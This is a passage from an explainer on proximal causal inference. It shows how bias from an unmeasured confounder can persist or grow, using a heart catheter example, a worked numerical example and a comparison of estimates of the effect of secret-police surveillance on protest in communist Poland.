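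The proxies can also miss a confounder altogether. The published version, *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions* (Cobzaru et al., 2024), gives an example from the data on heart catheters. Early measurements of patients' condition can serve as proxies for underlying illness, but they carry no information about a physician's training, which may influence both the use of catheters and the rest of the care.

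In the running example, suppose intent to misuse the app also affects notices and harm, contributing a bias of 0.04, and neither proxy reflects it. The proximal estimate removes the bias from distress but slightly increases the bias from intent, to 0.04/0.91 = 0.044, because accounting for distress removes the 9 percent of the variance in notices that distress explains.

Huang and McCartan compare the methods on data about secret-police surveillance and individual acts of protest in 206 municipalities in communist Poland. The number of local priests who secretly worked for the police is both the instrument and the treatment proxy. The outcome proxy is whether Russia had once occupied the area. On a standardised scale, the estimated effect of surveillance on protest is −0.81 with the instrument, −0.63 with the proximal method and −0.30 with an ordinary regression that adjusts for the number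 of priests. If that number is a valid instrument, some of the gap between −0.30 and −0.81 is amplified bias.
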